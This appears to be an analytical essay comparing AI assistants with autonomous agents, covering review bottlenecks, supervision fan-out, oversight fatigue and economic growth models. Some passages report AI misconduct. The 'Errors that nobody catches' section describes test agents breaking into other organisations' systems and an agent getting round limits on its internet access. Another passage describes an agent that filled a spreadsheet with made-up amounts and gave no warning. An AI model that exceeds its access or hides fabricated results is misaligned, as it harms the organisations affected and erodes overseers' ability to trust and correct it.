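The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the table shows that the share with comments fell from 39% to 21%. The number with comments therefore grew about 1.7-fold, hardly more than the number of reviewers. If the company had required comments on 39% of pull requests, the same reviewing effort would have supported 1.7-fold growth instead of 3.1-fold.

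It is unclear whether the company lost anything by reviewing less. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and AI-written changes weren't followed by an unusual number of bug fixes. But these measures would miss hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain. Past human review may also have caught fewer mistakes than its supporters believe. Pull requests the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to get from a first human review to approval.

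### From code to finished software

Review is only one of the human steps between writing code and having a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for sharing and managing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. They compared successive generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that work alongside the developer; and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

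With all three kinds of tools, developers made 180% more commits, which are small saved batches of code changes. They worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more software. With the earlier tools too, most of the extra activity never reached a release. Agents that worked alongside developers increased the lines of code written by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the loss to human steps that AI didn't speed up. In their model, each stage of production combines AI output with human effort, and their results imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This number measures how easily one input can replace the other, and a low value means that it can't easily do so. If AI output A and human effort E both start at 1 and count equally, the output of a stage is

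(0.5 × A^(−3) + 0.5 × E^(−3))^(−1/3)

The exponent is −3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3. Doubling A while E stays at 1 raises output by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises it by 26%, and larger increases add almost nothing more. Amdahl's law has the same form with an elasticity of 0.5, which would allow output to double. The equal weights are invented, but they illustrate how tightly the estimated elasticity limits output.

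This tells us little about agents that work alone. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity*, another article from MIT's business school, that the researchers calculated no effect of these agents on releases because the agents can't release software themselves. The 30% therefore comes from autocomplete and from the agents that developers supervise as they work. If companies let agents test and release software on their own, the figure could be much higher.

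The number of new apps rose in several of the four app marketplaces that the researchers examined, but the total use of new apps in their first three months did not. The additional apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them. Checking alone can't solve this problem, because people may not want an app even if it has no flaws.

### Checking without reading everything

Testing is the way to check software that takes the least human effort. A person writes down what a program should do in particular cases, and a computer checks them all in seconds or minutes. Writing tests instead of reviewing each result saves time when agents make many changes to the same program. But tests can only find mistakes in the cases they cover, and if the agent also writes the tests, it may repeat its misunderstanding in them.

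A formal proof can cover every case. In a system such as Lean, a language for mathematical proofs, a small program checks each step, so nobody has to read the proof, however long it is. People still need to read the claim it proves, because an agent could prove that its program always returns a list in alphabetical order when the program only returns an empty list. Preventing this requires an exact description of what the work should achieve, and few people could write one for a marketing plan.

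AI reviewers can judge work that has no exact description. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They found that 82% of the criticisms that only AI reviewers raised were correct. Three AI reviewers together criticised 83% of the parts of a paper that a human panel criticised, but made only 46% of the panel's specific criticisms. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism more often than two people did (20.9% compared with 3.4%).

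This overlap matters for anyone who hopes to replace a person with several AI reviewers. Suppose 10% of an agent's results are wrong and one AI reviewer catches 80% of the mistakes, leaving 2% of results wrong. A second reviewer that is equally good and fails independently would reduce this to 0.4%. If it misses the same mistakes as the first, 2% of results are still wrong. Catalini and colleagues expect the agent and its AI reviewer to share blind spots too, which would let firms believe they had verified work when they hadn't.

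Another option is for a person to review a random sample. Suppose an agent completes 1,000 tasks and gets 20 of them wrong. Reviewing all 1,000 results takes 167 hours at ten minutes each. Reviewing 100 takes 17 hours and finds two mistakes on average. If all 20 mistakes have the same cause, finding two may be enough to fix the rest, but otherwise the other 18 go undetected.

Sampling can also show that an agent is reliable enough to work without review, but this takes longer where mistakes do more harm. A person needs to check about 300 results in a row without finding a mistake to be 95% sure that fewer than 1% are wrong, which takes 50 hours. Showing that fewer than 0.1% are wrong takes about 3,000 results and 500 hours. This evidence applies only to the model tested. A new model is probably better on average but may make new kinds of mistakes, so a careful firm has to repeat some of the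 checking after each improvement.

### The Bun rewrite

In 2026 agents rewrote Bun, a large and widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs, and the checking was mostly automatic. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), explains how he moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust. He discloses that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used an unreleased version of the company's Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite.

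According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, 64 copies of Claude translated 535,496 lines of code in about two days. Two AI reviewers checked each change for faults before it was saved. The translated code didn't compile at first, and the agents took about 12 more hours to fix about 1,600 errors.

Reading a program of that length at 500 lines an hour would take about six months of full-time work. Sumner put his effort into the process instead. AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026), a blog post that strongly supports the rewrite, lists the steps. Sumner had a guide to the translation and an analysis of how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory. He tried the method on three files first, and changed the process when agents misused a command for setting changes aside. The agents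 then used the compiler's error messages as a list of work. Quick tests came next, followed by Bun's full test suite.

Sumner says that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has used the Rust version of Bun since a release on 17 June, that the tool starts 10% faster on Linux, and that otherwise hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Willison (2026) found a Bun version number in his own copy of Claude Code that was newer than any official release. This supports the claim that the new version is in use, but it does not show how many mistakes the new code contains.

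A translated program is unusually easy to check because the original defines what it should do. Bun also had a large set of tests, and Rust's compiler rejects many memory errors. An agent that writes a new product has no original to compare it with. The Bun rewrite shows that one person can oversee far more work than they could read, provided that somebody has already defined what counts as correct.

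### How supervising agents affects the supervisor

So far, R has stood for the time a careful review takes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that people who supervise agents for a long time become worse at it. Two of the three work at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

They describe several causes. A user has to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's steps, judging whether each is safe and foreseeing the consequences. The agent produces more information than anyone can follow, and asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. Over longer periods, people lose skills because the agent does the work that used to keep them in practice. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation, since the better the machine is, the less prepared its operator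 is for its rare failures. If companies use tired users' approvals to train new models, the models may learn to produce whatever such users let through.

A supervisor who gets used to good results may catch fewer mistakes, which could cancel the benefit of a better model. Suppose 10% of an agent's results are wrong and its supervisor catches 90% of the mistakes, so 1% of all results are wrong and get through. If a new model makes only 5% of results wrong but the supervisor now catches only 60% of the mistakes, 2% get through.

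Mitchell and colleagues support their position mostly with research on earlier automation and on chatbots, and agents are too new for long-term studies. Their claim about skills is plausible, since people generally get worse at things they stop doing, but nobody knows how quickly this happens when people use agents. The reviewers in the study by He and colleagues did approve more changes without comment, possibly because they were tired or because they sensibly spent less time on changes that software had already checked.

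Mitchell and colleagues recommend remedies including deliberate interruptions that make users think, breaks and rotation between roles, and practice that preserves skills. All of these take human time. If they lengthened the review in the first example from 10 minutes to 15, the highest possible speed-up would fall from 6 times to 4 times.

### Errors that nobody catches

An agent's mistake can also do damage far outside its task. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems, and OpenAI took about a week to establish that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). That same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, according to Axios. In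 September, after an agent got round the limits on its internet access, OpenAI announced a much wider pause in the training and use of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The average cost of a task leaves out incidents like these, but they can outweigh all the costs it includes. If one run in 100,000 led to an incident that cost $10 million, the average cost per run would rise by $100, as much as a correct result was worth in the earlier examples.

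## One person directing several agents

Many arrangements lie between an assistant whose every suggestion a person reads and an agent that nobody supervises. They differ in the size of the decisions left to the person. A programmer can approve every command before a coding agent runs it, review only the finished changes, or review only whole features. Suppose a week's work takes 600 commands, which make up 30 changes and three features.

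| The programmer decides on | Decisions | Time per decision | Total human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every command | 600 | 15 s | 150 min |
| Every change | 30 | 4 min | 120 min |
| Every feature | 3 | 20 min | 60 min |

The times are invented. Judging features instead of changes saves an hour because a feature contains ten times as much work as a change but takes only five times as long to judge. If a feature took ten times as long to judge, the switch would save nothing.

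With a weak model, the programmer has to stay near the top of the table because whole features would come back broken. A better model lets the programmer move down the table and get more done without reading any faster.

### Fan-out

Robotics researchers studied this problem about twenty years before coding agents appeared. They call the number of machines one person can keep productively busy the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from how long a robot can work alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level and how long a person needs to get it going again.

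fan-out = time alone / time per interaction + 1

The 1 stands for the robot the person is currently dealing with. If an agent works alone for 30 minutes and each interaction takes five, the fan-out is 7, because the person can attend to six other agents before the first one needs them again. If it works alone for 60 minutes, the fan-out is 13.

In *Fan-out* (2004), Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots that searched a maze for ten targets. Each player had 18 robots. The researchers first paid students to play one at a time, but some hardly tried, so they switched to races with cash prizes.

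| Robot | What it does at an obstacle | Fan-out in a crowded maze | Fan-out in a more open maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | Stops | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounce | Bounces off and continues if it can get closer to its goal | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plan | Works out a way round obstacles within its sensor range | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Smarter robots raised the fan-out because they kept going for longer. The effort per interaction was about the same for all three types, although Olsen and Wood had to infer it from the other two measurements. Their formula is slightly different because it leaves out the added 1 and counts all the time a robot is active.

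They also found that fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6 when the bounce robots moved five times as fast, because the robots ran into trouble sooner. The same would happen with AI agents, so fan-out is a poor measure of how much a person gains. The next table shows how much work a fully occupied person gets through, counted in pieces of the original size.

| Change to the agent | Time alone (min) | Interaction (min) | Fan-out | Work per hour of the person's time |
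|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 5 | 7 | 12 pieces |
| Works twice as fast | 15 | 5 | 4 | 12 pieces |
| Takes on pieces twice as big | 60 | 5 | 13 | 24 pieces |
| Needs half as much interaction | 30 | 2.5 | 13 | 24 pieces |
| Takes on pieces twice as big, which need twice the interaction | 60 | 10 | 7 | 12 pieces |

Someone who already directs as many agents as they can handle gains nothing from faster agents or more of them. So the argument that agents gain more because they can run faster and in greater numbers holds only for agents that nobody has to attend to. A person who directs agents gains when the size of each task grows faster than the time needed to specify and check it. If checking time grows in proportion to the work, as in the review formula of the previous section, the gain disappears.

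### Why people manage fewer agents than the formula allows

Olsen and Goodrich divide each interaction into choosing which robot to help, finding out what has happened to it, planning what it should do, and instructing it. They think finding out what has happened probably limits fan-out the most, however capable the robots are. Someone who returns to a half-finished program after an hour on other things has to work out again what they asked for and why. If this adds three minutes to the five-minute interaction, the fan-out falls from 7 to 4.75.

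Agents may also have to wait for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the waiting time to the time per interaction:

fan-out = time alone / (time per interaction + waiting time) + 1

With an average wait of five minutes, the person in the example can keep four agents busy instead of seven.

Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones. Accounting for the time drones spent waiting for the operator lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on the software that helped the operator. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that anything was wrong, and 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone. Even when the software armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds, the predicted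 fan-out was still 36% lower. The operators who did worst had software that warned them of busy periods ahead and suggested changes to the schedule. They became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences between versions could easily be due to chance.

Making a software agent wait does less harm than making a drone wait. A coding agent that has stopped to ask a question can safely wait all night, and starting a few extra agents is cheap, so the person always has something to review. But failing to notice a problem does as much harm as it did with the drones, because an agent that has misunderstood its task keeps working.

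Agents can wait less by asking fewer questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer one question at a time. One agent's question can therefore delay another agent whose question only the person can answer. The answers to some questions about how a program should behave are already in the program's tests. A better model might find them there, which would leave the person more time for the other agents.

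How far people trust an agent matters as well. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) distinguish between how long a robot can work alone and how long its operator thinks it can. They found that two common formulas overestimated fan-out, and that actual fan-out falls as the gap between ability and estimate grows. Olsen and Wood had seen something similar in their mazes, where players often gave the robots only short-term goals because they didn't trust them to solve small problems. When a new model comes out, users don't yet know how much more it can do, so they get some of the benefit only after they have learned this, whereas an unsupervised agent gets it from the first day.

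### How long people leave agents alone

Most of the data on how people use agents comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers its coding agent, Claude Code, up to February. It measures the length of a "turn", the time from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. Someone who needs another 45 seconds to read the result and reply could keep only two such agents busy. But the longest one in a thousand turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in late September 2025 and more than 45 minutes in early January 2026.

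Anthropic points out that this increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. It concludes that better models weren't the only cause, and that people could already have let existing models work unsupervised for longer. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Turn length is a rough measure, since a faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn.

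Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is the clearest sign in the data that people step in less as agents improve, but by December the staff also had four more months of practice, and they work for the company that makes the agent.

Users also supervise differently as they gain experience:

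| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without asking for approval | about 20% | over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% | about 9% |

Anthropic takes the rise in interruptions as evidence that experienced users are still watching. That is plausible, but the rise could also reflect a change in how users stop the agent, because those who approve every step can refuse one, while those who have switched approval off can only interrupt.

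A later study by Anthropic, of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, reports that people use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week. That may include time when the agent is working while they do something else, so the figure doesn't measure how much attention the agent takes.

OpenAI's figures point to more agents per person. By October, its researchers' agents did 5.7 eight-hour days of work per person per day, up from 0.5 (see the section on agents' gains). If that is running time, each researcher had almost six agents running throughout an eight-hour working day, or about two around the clock. Few employers could afford that much computing, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in publicizing heavy use of agents.

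### Do people still add anything?

If agents did just as well without a director, fan-out would only measure how much supervision was unnecessary. For *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford recorded the screens of 48 freelance professionals doing 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four agents.

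On tasks that both people and agents completed, the agents took 88% less time. People charged about $25 per task, while the two agents whose costs the researchers could estimate cost $0.94 and $2.39. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower, and some failures were hard to spot. One agent could not read scanned bills, so it filled a spreadsheet with made-up amounts and gave no warning. A person who checks in every half hour could easily miss that.

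Wang and colleagues had a person do only the step where an agent had got stuck, finding the right files. The agent then did the analysis correctly, 69% faster than a person working alone. This was a single demonstration, chosen because the agent had failed in a way that was easy to fix.

The study also provides rare independent data on how people divide work with AI. About a quarter of the professionals used AI tools. Three quarters of those used them for single steps, and the rest used them for the whole task. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24% faster than people without it, but those who handed over the whole task took 18% longer because they had to check and debug the result. The 18% figure is based on only about three people, who had chosen to work that way, and Wang and colleagues suspect that they were also less skilled at the task.

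*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the freelance marketplace Upwork, tested how much an expert's comments help an agent. Agents built on three models attempted 322 simple jobs that clients had once paid for. Experts marked each result against a list of requirements, and agents that failed could try again using the experts' comments.

| Agent's model | Jobs completed alone | Jobs completed after one round of comments | Share of retries that succeeded |
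|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

The strongest agent gained the least from the comments, but it also retried a smaller share of its failed jobs than the others did, so its smaller gain is not good evidence that people matter less as agents improve. If every failed job had had a second attempt, and each agent's success rate on retries had stayed the same, all three agents would have gained 14 or 15 percentage points. The gains would have been similar because the strongest agent made better use of the comments but had fewer failures to fix.

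At some point the second effect has to win. If comments rescue one failure in five, an agent that fails 60% of the time gains 12 points, and one that fails 5% of the time gains one. Yi and colleagues work out when feedback pays:

lowest job value at which feedback pays = extra cost of feedback / increase in success rate

If comments from the same expert cost $10 per job, the first agent should get them on any job worth more than about $83, but the second only on jobs worth more than $1,000.

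The test also doesn't show how much of the gain is due to the experts. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't let the agents try again without comments, and some second attempts would probably have succeeded anyway.

Hu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Why Human Guidance Matters in Collaborative Vibe Coding*, compared human direction with AI direction. "Vibe coding" means describing what a program should do and leaving the code to an AI model. The task was to reproduce a picture of an animal in code over 15 rounds. In each round, a director, either a person or GPT-5, chose the better of the last two versions and wrote an instruction for improving it. GPT-5 then wrote the code. Other people rated how closely the results resembled the original.

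After the first round, there was no clear difference between pictures directed by people and those directed by GPT-5. The pictures directed by people then got better, while those directed by GPT-5 got worse. Hu and colleagues also had people direct some rounds and GPT-5 direct the rest.

| Rounds directed by people | Average rating in the last three rounds |
|---|---|
| All | 2.70 |
| 75% | 2.23 |
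| 50% | 2.02 |
| 25% | 1.85 |
| None | 1.68 |

When GPT-5 took a quarter of the rounds, almost half of the human advantage disappeared, and none of the mixed groups improved from round to round. Progress in this task was evidently easy to undo. This gives someone directing agents a reason to worry about the steps they don't review, even if they review most of them.

People's instructions averaged 18 words, while GPT-5's averaged 755. GPT-5 did no better with a limit of 10, 20 or 30 words, so length wasn't the problem. It tended to describe the animal, whereas people said what was wrong with the current picture. GPT-5 also rated the two sets of pictures about equally, although people saw a clear difference.

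Hu and colleagues nevertheless found that the work went best when people wrote the instructions and AI chose between versions. The person then writes only a sentence or two per round, which would let them direct many agents at once.

It is doubtful that people would still have this advantage over today's models. Judging the likeness of a cartoon tiger is easy for people but was a known weakness of models in 2025, and Wang and colleagues' agents also had trouble with images. Models have improved a lot since then, and any advantage that depends on eyesight could disappear with the next release. In Merali's trial, described earlier, people already made the strongest models' written work worse.

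People also give agents information and permission that a more capable model couldn't supply for itself. In Anthropic's study, 35% of the times Claude Code stops to consult its user, it offers a choice between approaches, and 13% of the times it needs to clarify a vague request. A better model could guess more of these answers. In another 23% of cases, it needs a password or other access, or approval before it acts. Greater ability doesn't give an agent permission, so people will be needed for this until they decide to give permission in advance.

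### Does directing agents count as assistance?

A product can be both an assistant and an agent, because "assistant" is defined by when the work takes effect and "agent" by how many steps the system takes by itself. Suppose a coding agent works for an hour on a separate copy of a program, then submits a change that a programmer reads before adding it to the real program. The agent has taken hundreds of steps by itself, but the real program changes only if the programmer decides to add the work. If the agent adds the change itself, it is no longer acting as an assistant, even if it runs for the same hour on the same model.

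A product can take on larger pieces of work and still be assistance, as long as a person really decides on the result. This gets harder as the pieces grow. An average reader can read about 1,200 words in five minutes, and an hour of an agent's work can easily produce more than that. Someone directing 13 agents at once mostly sets goals and checks samples, as a department manager does, so although they can still reject a result, they often won't know when they should.

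Experienced users who let Claude Code run without approval have gone further in giving up control, at least over steps that take effect immediately. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions taken by agents built on its models are irreversible, so users can usually undo what they didn't approve. That makes mistakes less serious, but the agent still isn't working as an assistant, because the user reacts only after it has acted.

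Whether autonomous agents gain more than assistants depends partly on where one draws the line between them. Over those four months, Anthropic's staff stepped in less often and got more done, and their agents' success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These large gains from better models went to assistants if the work counts as assistance, and to autonomous agents if it counts as autonomy.

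## What economic models say about growth with and without autonomy

Comparisons of single tasks leave out the effects of a whole economy adopting assistants or agents. Firms reinvest part of what they earn, and if AI speeds up research, the resulting inventions make everyone more productive. In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) estimated how much the choice between them might matter. He compared two extreme futures. In "Tool World" AI only ever assists people, while in "Agent World" it can replace them and firms can run as many copies as their hardware allows. Sytsma cites Gwern for the case for agents and the physicist Max Tegmark for the case for tools, and he wanted to put numbers on a debate that had mostly lacked them.

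### RAND's two worlds

In both worlds, an economy's output Y depends on its capital K (machines and buildings), its labour and its level of technology A. In Tool World only people supply labour. If L_H is the number of human workers,

Y = K^0.35 × (A × L_H)^0.65

In Agent World, firms also employ L_AI agents, each of which does the work of ω people (the Greek letter omega):

Y = K^0.35 × (A × (L_H + ω × L_AI))^0.65

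The number of agents is proportional to the stock of computing hardware:

L_AI = χ × computing hardware

Here χ (chi) is the number of agents that one unit of hardware can run. If agents doubled the effective workforce while capital and technology stayed the same, output would rise by 57%, and a tenfold increase in the workforce would multiply output by about 4.5. Part of the extra output then goes into more machines and computing hardware, which raises output again.

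AI also helps with research, which raises A. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive. In Agent World, agents join the research staff, and each does the work of 1 to 20 people. Sytsma assumes that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so steady progress requires more and more researchers. The supply of human researchers grows slowly, but firms can add agents as fast as they buy hardware.

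Many of these quantities are unknown, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time drawing random values for them from wide ranges.

| | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). Its GDP in 2045 was on average about 3.6 times Tool World's, though this figure appears elsewhere in the report rounded to "three times" or "nearly four times".

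The average of 3.6 is a poor guide to a typical run. An economy that grows at Agent World's median rate for twenty years ends up about 1.65 times as large as one that grows at Tool World's median rate. The average is much higher because Agent World became several orders of magnitude richer in some runs. A single run in which it ended up 1,000 times as rich would add 1 to the average.

### How much the assumptions decide

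Sytsma calls the faster growth of Agent World unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as an economy where human population growth limits economic growth. In his formula for Tool World, AI raises output only by helping researchers. The formula therefore leaves out the direct gains when a consultant writes memos faster with an assistant or a translator uses one to produce better translations.

The boost that researchers get from tools doesn't improve either. It stays fixed throughout each twenty-year run, while computing gets 15% cheaper every year and agents multiply. Sytsma is therefore comparing fixed tools with a growing number of agents, so we can learn little from his result about whether agents gain more than assistants when the model behind both improves.

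Agent World depends on an equally strong assumption, that AI labour is a perfect substitute for human labour. The billionth agent adds as much to the effective workforce as the first, and nobody has to instruct or check any of them. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would probably be much lower if people and agents needed each other, because the human workforce would then limit growth in Agent World too. He also assumes that developers have made agents safe, and that displaced workers find something else to do without unrest or a slump.

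Many of the general economic values in the model, such as the savings rate, are standard or based on data, but Sytsma calls those that describe AI far more uncertain. The most important is χ, the number of agents per unit of hardware, whose highest value is 1,000 times its lowest. The next most important are the share of GDP that goes into computing hardware, which ranges from 0.3% to 10%, and the productivity of agents in research. Sytsma calls the ranges for the number and productivity of agents "highly speculative".

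Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, by an average of 0.1 percentage points a year. Sytsma's formula for research in Agent World leaves out the boost that human researchers get from tools, and agents in these runs were too scarce and too close to human ability to make up for it. A real economy that allowed agents could keep its tools, so these runs look more like an artifact of the formula than evidence that autonomy slows growth.

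Growth in Agent World depends heavily on what share of researchers are agents. Agent World grows only slightly faster than Tool World when agents make up less than a quarter of researchers, but by 2045 it grows more than 25 percentage points a year faster when they make up 90% or more. Much of this jump is arithmetic. The research workforce is twice as large as with people alone when half of researchers are agents, ten times as large at 90%, and a hundred times as large at 99%.

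Sytsma takes this as a sign that partial adoption captures only a fraction of the benefits. But the runs with a high share of agents are the ones where hardware happened to be plentiful and agents cheap to run, so they don't show that a country with few agents would gain by dismissing its last human researchers.

Sytsma also asked how valuable the safety of Tool World would have to be to make up for the growth lost by 2045. It would have to be worth about 2.8 times 2025 GDP to a planner who hardly minds risk, but only 1.2 times to a very cautious one, because a cautious planner gives little weight to the few runs in which Agent World becomes extremely rich. Sytsma considers this a low bar if the alternative includes a chance of catastrophe. The bar rises to between 2.4 and 7.7 times GDP if the difference in growth continues after 2045.

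### Weak links

Agents in the RAND model can do everything that people can, but growth looks different if people still have to do some of the necessary work. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) starts from William Baumol's 1967 observation that sectors with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of GDP, while sectors with slow productivity growth tend to take up a larger share. Once food is cheap, people spend their money on things that have not become cheaper. Growth may therefore depend less on what an economy does well than on what is essential and hard to improve.

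In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones calls hard-to-improve tasks "weak links". He points out that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive.

Weak links also affect who earns the money. Suppose a firm sells safety reports on bridges. Each report needs calculations, which AI does, and the judgment of an engineer. Let the amounts of both start at 1. If neither can easily replace the other, output might be

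1 / (0.5/AI work + 0.5/human work)

which is Amdahl's law again. Suppose also that competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output. The table shows what happens as AI work becomes more abundant and the engineers work as much as before. The two right-hand columns show the same firm if AI could replace the engineers perfectly, so that output is just the average of the two inputs.

| AI work | Output with a weak link | Engineers' income | Output with perfect substitutes | Engineers' income |
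|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 0.89 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 1.65 | 5.5 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.96 | 50.5 | 0.50 |

With a weak link, output never exceeds 2, and almost all of it goes to the engineers. The owners of the AI supply a hundred times as much work as at the start but earn about a twenty-fifth of what they earned then. Calculations are so plentiful that another one is worth almost nothing, while another hour of judgment turns unused calculations into a finished report. With perfect substitutes, output grows without limit and the engineers earn what they earned before.

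In the first case, suppose an assistant helps the engineers do 10% more judgment work in the same time. This raises output by about 5% when AI work is at 1, and by almost 10% when AI work is at 100. So better agents can make an assistant more valuable if the assistant speeds up the step that agents can't do.

The engineers are paid so well only because their judgment is scarce. If anyone could learn it in a week, newcomers would compete and pay would fall. The owners of the AI could also keep more of the money if there were only two or three of them. But labour's share of income has stayed substantial even in sectors that machines have largely taken over, such as farming and manufacturing, according to a publication by the Spanish business school IESE.

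Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have applied the idea to American history. Marginal Revolution's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026) quotes their finding that the productivity of capital has grown at least five percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour and general technology combined. They attribute the gains from automation mainly to moving tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve fast. They expect AI to accelerate growth gradually, because the tasks that remain with people hold back the rest.

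Gradual growth can still be very fast by historical standards. Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post critical of their work. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, with automation coming sooner than Jones and Tonetti allow for. Much of this dispute is about when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. These weak links limit growth only until then, after which something else will limit it, perhaps the supply of electricity or chips.

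### Who gains from autonomy

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, compare autonomous and non-autonomous AI in a model of hierarchical firms, where less knowledgeable people do the routine work and pass exceptions to more knowledgeable "solvers". Autonomous AI can do routine work, solve exceptions or advise, while non-autonomous AI can only advise. They find that total output is higher with autonomous AI, but that it mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while non-autonomous AI mainly benefits the least knowledgeable.

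A simplified example with invented numbers shows how both findings can hold. Ten junior employees of an insurer each review ten claims a day and can settle 60% of them. They pass the rest to a senior colleague, who has time for 20. An AI system can settle 80% of claims. If it is autonomous, the insurer has enough computing power for it to handle another 100 claims by itself, while the juniors keep using it for advice.

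| | Claims examined | Settled without the senior | Passed to the senior | Settled by the senior | Total settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| AI that only advises | 100 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| AI that also works alone | 200 | 160 | 40 | 20 | 180 |

An AI adviser lets each junior settle eight claims a day instead of six. The senior now gets exactly as many claims as they can handle, so a second senior would add nothing and the first has little leverage to ask for a raise. Autonomous AI brings the queue back to 40 claims and makes the senior's time scarce again. The juniors lose because each now settles no more claims than an agent, so no employer will pay them much more than an agent costs.

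In a model of this kind, autonomy should raise output, because a firm can always use autonomous AI only for advice, just as Gwern's agents could always act as tools. This reasoning does not hold if firms deploy agents without checking them and others bear the losses from the agents' mistakes.

In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that AI that augments people ultimately generates far more value than AI built to imitate them, because it creates new abilities, products and services. In his account, imitative AI replaces workers, who then lose bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the technology, whereas people augmented by AI can still insist on a share of what it creates. He thinks technologists, executives and policymakers currently have too much incentive to automate.

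Imitation might be worth less than augmentation because a machine that copies a bank clerk perfectly saves the bank at most the clerk's wage, while a service that nobody could offer before has no such limit. The RAND model can't include this advantage because its economy has only one kind of output. The claim is also hard to test, since nobody can count the products that augmentation would bring.

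Brynjolfsson's distinction also differs somewhat from the one between assistants and agents. An agent that checks the sensors on every bridge in a country each night does something people never did, and it replaces nobody. An assistant that lets one lawyer do the work of five may put four lawyers out of work. His argument about value therefore favours AI that does new things, whether or not a person approves each result. The argument about bargaining power applies more directly to assistants, because they can't work without a person's decisions, though they may need only one lawyer to make them.

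### AI research as a test

Agents have probably advanced furthest in AI research, where the people who use them also build them. If autonomy leads to runaway growth, that growth should appear there first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company that delegates a growing share of its development work to AI but does not yet have an AI system that could design its own successor.

Anthropic has since tried to measure that share. In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, it reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they are not independent.

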